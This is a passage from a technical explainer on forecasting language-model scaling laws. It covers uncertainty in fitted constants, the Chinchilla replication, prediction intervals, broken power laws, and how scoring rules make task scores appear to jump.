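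The two-resource formula can also extrapolate poorly to a new ratio of tokens to parameters. If every run in the fit uses 20 tokens per parameter and the two exponents are equal, the parameter term and the data term shrink in exact proportion, so the runs determine the sum of the two terms but not how it splits between them. A forecast at 20 tokens per parameter would be unaffected, but one at 200 could be badly wrong. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) studies cases like this, where the constants can change with almost no effect on the fit. It refits each law 30 times, changing only the random starting points of the fitting software, and finds that the spread in the constants carries over into predictions for held-out runs.

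*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that when several sets of constants fit equally well, the software settings determine which set the forecaster extrapolates. The forecaster can check for this by refitting from many starting points, which takes little compute and no new training runs.

### From an error in loss to an error in compute

Forecasting an onset means solving the scaling law for compute, which multiplies a small proportional error in excess loss by 1/α. In the worked example, 1/α is 6.7, so a 1% error in excess loss shifts the forecast compute by nearly 7%.

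An error in the floor has the same effect, because it changes the excess loss. At a loss of 1.95, the worked example has an excess loss of 0.25 and needs about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Raising the floor from 1.70 to 1.75, with the other constants fixed, cuts the excess to 0.20. The compute needed rises by a factor of (0.25/0.20)^6.7, or about 4.4, to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, reaching a loss of 1.95 takes 11 months longer.

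Holding the other constants fixed overstates the error somewhat, because a real fit would adjust them. The refitted law, with a floor of 1.75 and an exponent of 0.157, reaches a loss of 1.95 at 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the compute actually needed. Its predicted loss at 10^25 FLOP differs from the true law's by only 0.022 nats, or about 1%, so either law would be adequate for forecasting loss.

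The discrepancy grows as the target loss approaches the floor. Reaching a loss of 1.85 takes 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP under the true law and 1.7 × 10^27 under the refitted one, more than five times as much. A loss of 1.75 is reachable with a very large but finite amount of compute under the true law, but unreachable with any amount under the refitted one.

The standard errors in the table can be converted to errors in compute in the same way. With four runs at tenfold spacing and 1% scatter, the forecast at 10^25 FLOP has a standard error of about 2% of excess loss if the floor is known and 17% if it isn't. These correspond to about 15% and a factor of three in compute. A forecast of the compute at which an ability appears would have a larger error, because the forecaster also has to estimate the loss at which it appears.

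### The Chinchilla replication

The best-known dispute over error bars concerns the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted at DeepMind. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce it in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without the original data, they extracted 245 runs from a published plot, reading parameters and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. The colour scale limited the precision of the loss to about 0.01. They excluded five runs with very little data per parameter from their main fit.

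Hoffmann and colleagues reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018 for the same exponent, which gives an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published interval would take about 50² times the 240 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues used, or 600,000, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

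The cause was the fitting software. One of the original paper's lead authors explained that the team had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the optimizer stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early each time the team refitted the law to resampled data to estimate the uncertainty in the constants. The constants therefore barely moved from their starting values, which made the uncertainty interval misleadingly narrow.

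The published constants were therefore off as well:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| Parameter exponent | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| Data exponent | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The paper also introduced a rounding error by printing the data exponent as 0.28 rather than 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

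With unrounded constants and the best split of compute, both laws predict a loss of 2.55 at 10^20 FLOP, within the range of the runs. They differ by 0.01 nats at 10^21 FLOP, by 0.04 at 10^23 and by 0.07 at 10^25. They differ far more in how much compute they predict is needed to reach a given loss. For a loss of 1.95, the original law predicts about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP and the refitted one about 1.5 × 10^24, six times as much.

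The original constants also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. The refit gives about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods. But Besiroglu and colleagues find that for models trained on 10^26 FLOP or more, their fit is consistent with anything between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter, which is too wide a range to help a developer much in planning a run of that size.

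The five omitted runs make up 2% of the data, but they have high leverage because they lie at the edge of the range. Putting them back raises the estimated floor from 1.82 to 1.89, an increase of more than twice its standard error of 0.03, and nearly triples the standard error of the data exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues had a reason to exclude them, since the formula fits them badly, but the floor's standard error does not include the uncertainty in that decision.

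### Kinds of interval

A forecaster who reports an error bar may mean several different things by it. The standard error derived above describes the position of the fitted line, that is, the average result of many runs at the target scale. A developer usually plans a single large run, which will have scatter of its own. A prediction interval allows for this by adding one under the square root:

σ·√(1 + 1/K + (u* − ū)²/S_uu)

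For four runs at tenfold spacing and a target three factors of ten beyond the largest, including the target run's own scatter raises the error only from 2.1σ to 2.3σ. This scatter matters more when the target is close to the data or the fit uses hundreds of runs, because the line is then well determined and scatter is nearly all the remaining error. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found this when predicting benchmark scores from public leaderboards. Nearly all of its 95% prediction intervals contained the observed score, and their width came mainly from differences between models that the law could not explain. Adding more models to the fit would not narrow the intervals by much.

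Scaling-law papers most often use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. The researcher randomly resamples the original runs, with repeats allowed, refits the law, and does this hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of the results gives an interval. This method needs no formula for the standard error, which is convenient for curves with many constants.

The resampling method can considerably change the estimated uncertainty. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) samples 90% of its runs without replacement, 100 times, and treats the resulting narrow intervals as a sign of stable estimates. But any two of those samples share most of their runs. For a simple average of independent runs, the spread between such samples is only a third of the true standard error. A fitted curve should behave similarly, so the intervals probably need to be about three times as wide.

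*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) computes its intervals by resampling only the held-out runs used to test its laws, and warns that they leave out uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the laws. The intervals are useful for judging the test set, but they would be misleading as error bars on a forecast for a larger model.

A scaling law can predict well even when the data only loosely determine its constants. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, trained models of five sizes on stock-market orders and fitted the standard two-resource formula. Fitted to models of up to 366 million parameters, the formula predicted the loss of a 1.27-billion-parameter model to within 0.53%. Yet the 90% bootstrap interval ran from 5.07 to 5.53 for the loss floor and from 0.28 to 0.49 for the parameter exponent. Errors in the constants largely cancel close to the data,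 but would cancel less at greater distances.

Bryant and Liu argue that a bootstrap interval is the wrong tool for a new prediction. It shrinks as the number of runs grows, even if the formula is systematically off at large scale, and it omits the scatter of the new run. They use conformal prediction instead, which builds the interval from the errors of earlier forecasts. For a forecast in compute, their procedure works as follows:

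1. Put the runs in order of compute, and fit the law to the lowest 40%.
2. Predict the loss of every run above that cut, and record how far each prediction misses in log loss.
3. Raise the cut by 5% of the runs and repeat, until it passes 85%.
4. Pool all the recorded errors and find the range that leaves out 5% at each end.
5. Fit the law to all the runs, predict the new loss, and apply that range to the prediction.

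The resulting 90% interval can be lopsided, which helps when a formula tends to err in one direction. The method needs at least 19 recorded errors, so it suits a large grid of runs better than a ladder of four runs.

Bryant and Liu tested the standard scaling formula, their own formula and Farseer's on seven Farseer runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The standard formula overestimated the loss of these runs and had a wide uncertainty interval. The other two came close to the actual loss and had narrow intervals. This is a fairly easy test because the extrapolation is short.

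Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which implies that the new run's error is equally likely to take any rank among the recorded errors. This is reasonable when the new run lies about as far beyond the data as the held-out runs lay beyond the cuts. At greater distances the assumption fails, but the interval keeps the same percentage width whether the new run uses twice the compute or a thousand times as much. The interval from the regression formula does widen with distance. A forecaster could combine the two methods by recording errors separately for each extrapolation distance, though few sets of runs are large enough to do this well.

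Forecasters can test the prediction intervals from any method by counting how often they contain the actual result. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which trains neural networks to predict task accuracy, tested intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes. The intervals contained 74.6% with one network and 77.6% with another, so they were slightly too narrow. Few papers on loss forecasts report such a count, and a developer with only one large run to predict can't do the test at that scale.

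All these intervals are valid only if the fitted form still holds at the target. The regression and bootstrap intervals also require it to hold across the existing runs. The conformal interval can account for a misfit that already appears among those runs, but not one that begins beyond them. Zhao and Ren state the same assumption for their own widening band, which depends on a fixed floor and a power law. In the worked example, suppose the exponent drops from 0.15 to 0.10 just above the largest pilot run, at 10^22 FLOP. The excess loss at 10^25 FLOP is then 0.35 instead of 0.25, but the 95% interval from four runs at tenfold spacing, with 1% scatter and a known floor, ends at about 0.27. More pilot runs below 10^22 FLOP would narrow that interval around the wrong value. Allowing for the change would require a curve with more than one slope.

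## Broken power laws and the limits of fitting them

A broken power law allows the slope of a scaling curve to change at one or more scales, called breaks. It can describe curves that a single exponent cannot, such as those that stay flat and then drop. It also tends to extrapolate such curves better when some of the fitted runs lie beyond the break. But if a sharp break lies beyond all the fitted runs, a forecaster will see almost no sign of it in the fit.

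### The formula

Astrophysicists commonly use smoothly broken power laws to describe physical measurements. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, adapted them to neural networks:

y = a + b·x^(−c0)·∏(1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

Here y is a performance measure such as loss or error rate, x is the quantity being scaled (e.g. compute, parameters or data), and the product has one factor for each break.

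| Constant | What it sets |
|---|---|
| a | The limit that y approaches as x grows (the floor, if y is a loss) |
| b | The height of the curve above that limit |
| c0 | The slope before the first break |
| c_i | The change in slope at break i |
| d_i | The scale at which break i occurs |
| f_i | The width of break i (a small value makes it sharp) |

With no breaks, the formula has three constants and is the single-exponent law in different notation. Each break adds three constants, so a curve with one break has six and a curve with two has nine.

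Far below a break, its factor in the product is almost exactly 1. Far above it, the factor is close to (x/d_i)^(−c_i), which adds c_i to the slope. At scale x, the completed share of the slope change is s/(1 + s), where s = (x/d_i)^(1/f_i). This share is one half at the break and rises from 10% to 90% as scale grows by a factor of 81^f. That is a factor of 81 for a gradual break with f = 1 and 2.4 for a sharp one with f = 0.2.

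Caballero and colleagues use the formula to define emergence. They call any scaling curve with at least one break emergent, and the extreme cases have a large slope change c_i and a small width f_i. This definition is much broader than Wei and colleagues', since it includes curves that bend only slightly.

### Shapes that simpler curves cannot take

The single-exponent law L = E + A·C^(−α) has a first derivative of −α·A·C^(−α−1) and a second derivative of α(α + 1)·A·C^(−α−2). At every scale, the first is negative and the second is positive, so the loss always falls as C increases, but more and more slowly on linear axes.

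The first property rules out a reversal such as double descent, in which error falls as a model grows, rises for a while, and then falls again. A broken law can fit this with two breaks. If c0 + c1 is negative, the curve turns upwards at the first break, and the second break can turn it down again. The second property rules out an S-shape, in which improvement starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. A broken law produces this shape if c0 is zero, which makes the curve start flat at the level of random guessing, and a sharp break then turns it downwards.

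Researchers had already proposed two other extensions of the power law. One shifts the scale by a constant, which delays the start of the decline. This can produce a bend on logarithmic axes but still no S-shape on linear ones. The other, by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, includes the score G of random guessing:

(y − E)/(G − y)^p = b·x^(−c)

When x is small, the right-hand side is large, so y must stay close to G. The formula can therefore produce an S-shaped curve, but not one that falls and then rises again, because each value of y gives exactly one value of x and a curve that reverses passes through some values of y twice.

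### How well the broken form extrapolated

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on a benchmark of scaling curves that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues released. The benchmark has 72 vision curves, which show how an image classifier's error falls as pretraining data increases, and 20 language curves. For each curve, they fitted the formula to the smaller scales and measured its error on the larger ones. The percentages below show how often each form had the lowest error.

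| Form | Can reverse | Can be S-shaped | Best on vision | Best on language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with no floor | No | No | 2.78% | 10% |
| Single exponent with a floor | No | No | 4.17% | 5% |
| Shifted power law | No | No | 9.72% | 10% |
| Law with a random-guess level | No | Yes | 13.89% | 0% |
| Broken power law | Yes | Yes | 69.44% | 75% |

The broken form had the lowest error on 50 of the 72 vision curves and 15 of the 20 language curves. Some gains were large. For one big image model tested on ImageNet with ten examples per class, the typical log error fell from 0.127 with a single-exponent law plus a floor to 0.007 with the broken form.

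There was much less room for improvement on language-model loss. The single-exponent law already predicted the benchmark's five curves of this kind with an average error of about 0.10%, and the broken form reduced this to 0.07%. Most of the broken form's advantage on language came from machine translation and from BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tasks for language models.

Caballero and colleagues also fitted the formula to points read from OpenAI's published plot of GPT-4's loss. They extrapolated over a factor of more than 100,000 in compute and came close to GPT-4's result. But they made the forecast after the result was public, and OpenAI had predicted the same point in advance with a single-exponent law fitted to runs that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The accuracy of their forecast therefore isn't evidence that the curve needs a break.

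On several tests with Caltech101, an image collection, the broken power law had larger errors than a plain power law. Judging by eye, Caballero and colleagues suspect that the largest run used in the fit was near or before a break in these cases, and that there were too few points to tell a break from noise.

### Why a sharp break gives so little warning

Caballero and colleagues examined this problem by training very small, single-layer transformers on four-digit addition, using between 144 and 1,008 examples. They averaged results over more than 1,000 seeds at each dataset size, which removed most of the noise. The scaling curve had a sharp break at about 415 examples, where it became much steeper.

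The formula extrapolated the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. The largest dataset had 1,008 examples, so the successful forecast extended to at most 1.4 times that size. The smallest dataset was about a third of the way to the break, and the runs from that size up to 415 examples were not enough to predict what followed.

They then repeated the exercise on a noiseless simulation of the fitted curve, which is equivalent to having infinitely many seeds. The fit still needed points at 415 or more.

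The formula itself explains why. Well below a break, its factor lowers the excess loss by a fraction of roughly

c·f·(x/d)^(1/f)

The exponent 1/f determines how much the break affects loss at smaller scales. For a run at one hundredth of the break's scale, (x/d)^(1/f) is 0.01 when f = 1, but 10^(−10) when f = 0.2, because the ratio is raised to the fifth power. The table gives the exact reduction in excess loss for a slope change of 0.3.

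| Scale of the run | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the break | 0.3% | 6 parts in a trillion |
| 1/10 of the break | 2.8% | 0.6 parts in a million |
| 1/2 of the break | 11% | 0.2% |
| At the break | 19% | 4% |
| 10 times the break | 51% | 50% |

Both breaks halve the excess loss by the last row, so they matter equally to a forecast at that scale. Suppose individual runs scatter by 1% and the forecaster somehow knows the unbroken line exactly. At one hundredth of the break's scale, the forecaster would have to average about 45 runs for the gradual break's effect to be twice its standard error, and about 10^19 runs for the sharp break's.

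In exact arithmetic, noiseless points at any distance from the break would be enough to locate it, because every constant in the formula affects every point. But curve-fitting software commonly stops once a step improves the fit by less than about one part in 100 million. An effect of a few parts in a trillion is far below that limit, which probably explains why the fit required points at the break even in the noiseless simulation.

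A gradual break is also harder to detect than the table suggests, because the forecaster does not know the unbroken line and has to fit it to the same runs. For example, a forecaster might know the floor and have four runs spaced tenfold apart, the largest at one tenth of the break's scale. With f = 1, the best straight line on logarithmic axes passes within 0.9% of every run, so ordinary scatter could easily hide the bend. Extending that line to ten times the break's scale gives about twice the true excess loss.

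Caballero and colleagues also conclude from the addition example that no current method can extrapolate past another sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the largest run. If a sharp break lies well below the largest run, they conclude, the runs before it often contribute nothing to the forecast, so a forecaster may do better to drop them and fit a simpler curve to the rest. One exception is their example of training a model to imitate one given a prompt. Only one fitted point lay beyond the last break, and one point can't determine a slope, so the forecast's success had to depend on the earlier runs.

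### Testing whether one exponent is enough

Zhao and Ren define a power law by its constant slope on logarithmic axes, which a forecaster can check. The forecaster subtracts the floor from each run's loss, then calculates this slope between each pair of neighbouring runs. If a single exponent holds, the slopes should agree apart from noise.

For the gradual break above, with an exponent of 0.15 well before it, the local slopes between runs at tenfold spacing would be:

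| Pair of runs, relative to the break | Local slope |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 | 0.150 |
| 1/1,000 and 1/100 | 0.151 |
| 1/100 and 1/10 | 0.161 |
| 1/10 and 1 | 0.228 |

With 1% scatter, each slope has a standard error of about 0.006. The third slope is less than two standard errors above the first, so a forecaster could reasonably attribute the difference to chance. The fourth leaves little doubt that the slope is drifting, but by then the largest run has reached the break. Spacing the runs by doublings would raise the standard error to 0.02 and hide the drift for longer.

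The wrong floor can also make the slope drift. In the earlier example with the floor set 0.05 too high, the local slope rises from 0.155 to 0.160 over the four runs, although the true exponent is constant. A floor set too low makes the slope fall. So the forecaster should check whether a different floor removes the drift before concluding that there is a break.

Refitting the law as runs are added uses the same information more efficiently. The forecaster fits the smallest few runs, then refits after adding each larger run in turn. Under a single-exponent law, the estimated exponent should settle as runs accumulate. If it keeps moving in one direction by more than its standard error, the slope is probably changing.

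Residuals, the differences between the runs and the fitted curve, can show the same thing. When a curve steepens, the runs at both ends lie below the best straight line and those in the middle above it. The pattern reverses when a curve flattens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, recommends looking at the residuals as well as the exponent, and warns that a systematic pattern can also come from the data mixture or an optimizer problem.

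The most direct test is to leave the largest runs out of the fit and predict them. A common alternative is to leave out a random fifth of the runs, but Bryant and Liu point out that each of those runs has fitted runs on both sides of it in every dimension. This tests interpolation, so a single-exponent fit could pass easily and still miss a bend at the top of the range.

These checks help show whether the slope changes, but the forecaster also needs a rule for how many breaks to include. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the few largest runs available for fitting, fitting the rest with different numbers of breaks, and choosing the number that best predicts the runs set aside. The final test should use still larger runs that played no part in the choice.

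Another rule is to penalise each constant. The corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) measures how badly a curve fits and adds

2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

for k constants and n data points. The curve with the lowest total wins. With eight runs, the penalty is 12 for a single exponent with a floor and 96 for a curve with one break, so the break would have to improve the fit enormously. With 20 runs, the penalties are 7.5 and 18.5. The formula can't be applied at all to two breaks and eight runs, because there are more constants than data points.

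*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) applied several such tests together. It trained small models on eight amounts of text, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, with criteria for an adequate power law set before the results were examined. None of the main fits met all the criteria. In one case the power law explained 96.5% of the weighted variance, but a straight line in the logarithm of data had a better AICc (58.5 against 71.9). When each data size was left out in turn, the power law typically predicted at most two of the eight to within two standard deviations. These datasets are very small, and the study says that power laws may still hold under other training setups.

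By contrast, Barkeshli and colleagues' comparison of power laws with exponentials provides little evidence about breaks. Neither curve allows for a power law whose slope changes, so a power law could fit much better than an exponential even if the slope were drifting.

### Cheaper ways to let the slope change

A forecaster who finds a drifting slope need not pay for three more constants. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits language-model loss with the sum of two power laws:

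L = E + A·C^(−α) + B·C^(−β)

This sum has five constants, and the paper uses the same floor E for all the optimizers it compares. The term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the other gradually becomes the larger of the two and the slope becomes shallower. The sum can therefore describe diminishing returns but not a curve that steepens.

The sum also fixes the width of the transition, because it is equivalent to a broken power law in which f is one divided by the difference between the two exponents. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.15, f is about 2.9, and scale must grow by more than five factors of ten for the slope to go from 10% to 90% of the way from the first exponent to the second. A developer would see signs of such a gradual change over most of a normal series of runs.

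Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, use only one extra constant. Their models, which range from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, predict how a robot's surroundings will change after it acts. The prediction error follows

L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

which makes the logarithmic slope equal to α − 2γ·ln C. It changes by the same amount with every factor of ten in compute. Zholus and colleagues report that the law predicts error well beyond the fitted scales. At a great enough distance, though, the formula has to go wrong in some way, because the slope never settles. If γ is positive, the excess error falls faster and faster without limit.

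*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken law to several inputs at once, including parameters, data, training steps and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. This lets the scale of a break in one input depend on the others, so a larger model might reach a break with less data. With two inputs, each such break adds four constants, and the full formula has further terms for overfitting and badly chosen hyperparameters. The paper reports considerably more accurate extrapolations than earlier formulas, including one to scales ten times larger in several inputs at once. But when only one input varies, the formula reduces to the original broken law, so it presumably offers no more warning of a sharp break.

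### The overfitting objection

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a broken power law with enough breaks can closely follow any smooth curve. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the formula describes anything real. A critic can also object that adding a break can explain each new surprise afterwards, but the formula doesn't predict where the next break will be.

Caballero and colleagues reply that they judge the formula by its predictions for larger scales left out of the fit, and that it usually needs few breaks. This answers the first objection where those predictions are accurate, but not the second, which they largely concede with their own conclusion about sharp breaks.

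The number of training runs limits what fitting a broken power law can achieve. Caballero and colleagues fitted published GPT-3 results at seven model sizes and held out the eighth. A curve with one break has six constants, so seven points leave one degree of freedom. They show cases where this was enough because results varied little between seeds, but say that many other tasks would need many more points. They note that laboratories with more compute may therefore forecast better than universities.

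A later paper, *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found the broken law less reliable than its tally of wins suggests. It tested the same formulas and its own method on five collections of curves. The table shows average errors in log terms, so 0.04 is an error of about 4%. The language column combines the benchmark's 20 curves with 24 from small GPT-style models. ColPret is a collection of training results from many large language models, and the paper used 192 of its curves.

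| Method | Images | Language | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponent with a floor | 0.0823 | 0.0367 | 0.0545 | 0.1140 |
| Law with a random-guess level | 0.0415 | 0.0249 | 0.0410 | 0.0910 |
| Broken power law | 0.0406 | 0.0223 | 0.0998 | 0.0468 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 0.0280 | 0.0194 | 0.0271 | 0.0335 |

On images, the broken law was only slightly more accurate on average than the law with a random-guess level. It had been the most accurate on most individual image curves in the earlier test, but a few large errors can offset many small advantages in an average. It did much better than the other formulas on double descent, because they cannot represent that pattern. On ColPret, its error was nearly twice that of the single-exponent law (whose average leaves out a few curves on which the fit failed). The broken law's extra flexibility seems to have made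 its forecasts worse there.

Lee and colleagues also got a different result on the five language-model loss curves from the original benchmark, with an average error of 0.0010 for the single-exponent law and 0.0016 for the broken one. Both errors are tiny, but the broken law's is larger, so these results don't support adding a break when forecasting ordinary pretraining loss.

Bryant and Liu found a similar effect with their own formula. When they refitted it to large language-model runs, using one exponent for both parameters and data in the overfitting term improved the results. They suggest that the shared exponent helps determine the formula's constants when the number of distinct training examples and the total number processed are closely correlated across the runs. Such runs provide little information about the separate effects of these two numbers.

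### Bayesian forecasts that allow for breaks

A forecaster who fits one broken curve has to choose how many breaks it has and where they fall. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over many possible curves, and gives more weight to those that fit the runs better. The forecast is then a range of outcomes with a probability for each. Lee and colleagues found that fitting the broken law this way, with the standard sampling method, raised its average error on images from 0.0406 to 0.0645.

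They use a prior-data fitted network, a transformer trained entirely on synthetic curves, which learns to do the weighting in one step. It works as follows:

1. Draw a curve at random from the prior, with some added noise.
2. Cut the curve at some scale and give the network only the points before the cut.
3. Train the network to assign a high probability to the true values after the cut.
4. Repeat this for 1.6 million synthetic curves.
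5. Give the trained network the observed points of a real curve, and read off its probabilities for larger scales.

In the prior, some curves fall without a break, others fall throughout but have one to three breaks, and the rest fall, rise and fall again. The falling stretches follow either a shifted power law or the law with a random-guess level. The network doesn't need the number of breaks as an input.

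As the table shows, this method had the lowest average error on all four groups of curves. Allowing breaks in the prior accounted for part of the improvement, reducing the error on images from 0.038 to 0.032 and on double descent from 0.071 to 0.051, with no change on language. Adding curves that rise reduced the double-descent error further, to 0.033, but increased the language error from 0.015 to 0.019. Allowing for unusual shapes makes predictions less accurate when the real curves are simple. On the five language-model loss curves, the network's average error was 0.0013, slightly higher than the single-exponent law's.

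The network's probabilities were also generally better than those of the other Bayesian methods, although on ColPret an older network designed for training curves did about equally well. But its stated confidence still differed substantially from how often the outcome fell within it. Lee and colleagues report a mean squared gap of 0.051 on images and 0.115 on language, which by their definition means typical gaps of about 23 and 34 percentage points. A developer therefore can't count on this network's 90% interval to contain the result nine times in ten.

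The intervals also allow for only some kinds of break. In training, Lee and colleagues cut steadily falling curves only after their last break, so a curve that was falling at the cut always continued on the same segment. A curve that was rising at the cut could still turn downwards later. The network therefore learned to recognise breaks that had already happened and to predict the end of a rise, but not to predict a new break after a decline.

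Lee and colleagues chose this rule because, they argue, almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, so allowing for one would make the intervals too wide and the predictions poor. As a result, the network failed to predict the rise in one of their double-descent examples, where it received only the first falling stretch. They also point out that a flat stretch could mean either that the curve has reached its floor or that a steep decline has yet to begin.

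If a forecast of when an ability will appear ignores future breaks, its interval will be too narrow, and how much too narrow depends on how common breaks are. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a sharp break in each factor of ten of scale. Over three factors of ten, the chance of at least one is 27%. If every such break moved the result outside an otherwise accurate 90% interval, the interval would contain the result only about 66% of the time.

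## How smoothly falling loss can produce a sudden rise in task scores

A task score can jump even when the loss curve has no break. A benchmark converts a model's probabilities into points by a fixed rule, and many of these rules give no credit for an almost correct answer. The probabilities can therefore improve steadily over a wide range of compute while the score stays near zero, until the answers become good enough to earn points.

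### Exact-match scoring

Exact-match scoring gives one point if the whole answer is right and none otherwise. Suppose an answer has k tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p^k. For ten-token answers:

| Probability per token (p) | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
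| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose a model gets each token right independently with probability p, and a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes an average of three wrong tokens per answer and adds 11 points to the percentage of correct answers, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 removes only 1.9 but adds 80 points.

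Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, combine this rule with a scaling law. They use parameters as the measure of scale, but the argument is the same for compute. If the loss per answer token follows a power law with no floor, then −ln p = c·C^(−α), and the score is

exp(−k·c·C^(−α))

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is an S-curve that rises from zero to one and passes one half at

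C = (k·c / ln 2)^(1/α)

The answer length k appears only in the product k·c, so a longer answer shifts the curve right without changing its shape. Doubling the length multiplies the halfway point by 2^(1/α), which is about 1,000 when α = 0.1.

| Exponent of the answer loss (α) | Effect of doubling answer length on the halfway point | Growth in compute needed to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1,000 | × 2.5 × 10^13 |
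| 0.15 | × 100 | × 9 × 10^8 |
| 0.3 | × 10 | × 29,000 |
| 0.9 | × 2.2 | × 31 |

The last column shows that exact-match scoring alone doesn't produce a sudden jump. With an exponent of 0.15, as in the worked example for average loss, the score would take nearly nine orders of magnitude to climb from 10% to 90%. A sharp rise also requires the loss on the answers to fall much faster than the average loss on general text.

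Loss on a particular task sometimes seems to fall faster with model size than average loss does. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites three-digit addition scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Under the formula above, −ln(score) follows a power law for answers of any length. These scores imply an exponent of about 0.8 between the first two models and 0.9 between the last two, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found a parameter exponent of 0.34 for average loss.

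A power law through the first two scores would have predicted 72% for the largest model. That is fairly close to 80%, but the calculation uses hindsight and is sensitive to the smallest model's score. If that model's true score were 0.5%, the prediction would be 81%, and if it were 1.5%, the prediction would be 63%.

The derivation assumes that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for real models, although the derivation reproduces the general shape of the published curves. If errors tend to cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely correct than p^k implies.

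A forecaster can avoid this assumption by adding up the loss over the answer's tokens, each measured with the correct earlier tokens in place. If the total is S, then exp(−S) is exactly the probability that the model produces that answer when it samples from its own probabilities. When questions differ in difficulty, the average of exp(−S) is higher than exp(−S) calculated from the average S. If every question has a total loss of 4, the score is 1.8%. If half have a total loss of 1 and half a total loss of 7, the average is still 4 but the score is 18%. The score on a benchmark with mixed difficulty therefore starts to rise earlier and rises more gradually.

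The formula also sets no floor on the loss. If the loss levelled off at 0.07 nats per token, a ten-token answer could never reach a 50% score, however much compute the developer used. Leaving out the floor is reasonable for arithmetic, where each problem has one right answer, but not for tasks where several wordings are correct but the grader accepts only one.

### Multiple-choice scoring

A multiple-choice answer is often a single letter, so answer length can't explain a jump. The difficulty for a forecaster is that the score also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied this in five model families and twelve benchmarks. They broke the calculation of accuracy into steps:

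1. Take the log-probability that the model gives the right option, out of everything it could write next.
2. Convert this to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
4. Award a point if the right option has the largest share.

For each question, they measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions after the first step but only about 40% after the third. The fourth step reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

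Most of the damage occurs at the third step because the wrong options first affect the score there. Suppose the right option of four has a probability of 0.4. The model earns the point if the other three have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.6.

A larger model can even lose a point on a question where it gives the right answer a higher probability than a smaller model does. The smaller model might give the right option a probability of 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01, which earns the point. The larger one might give the right option 0.10, five times as much, but lose the point because it gives a plausible wrong option 0.15.

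Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem. A shift of probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them can compete with the right option, so shifts in opposite directions needn't cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute increases, but at any given probability for the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. An accurate forecast might therefore need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such trends can be extrapolated.

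They also tested the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each option's share and its correct value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). Although the Brier score changes smoothly, it was not much more predictable than the shares themselves, because it is calculated from them.

Trends on different questions can also cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose. On easy questions it rose, fell, and then improved steadily. The two patterns initially offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

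### The argument that emergence comes from the metric

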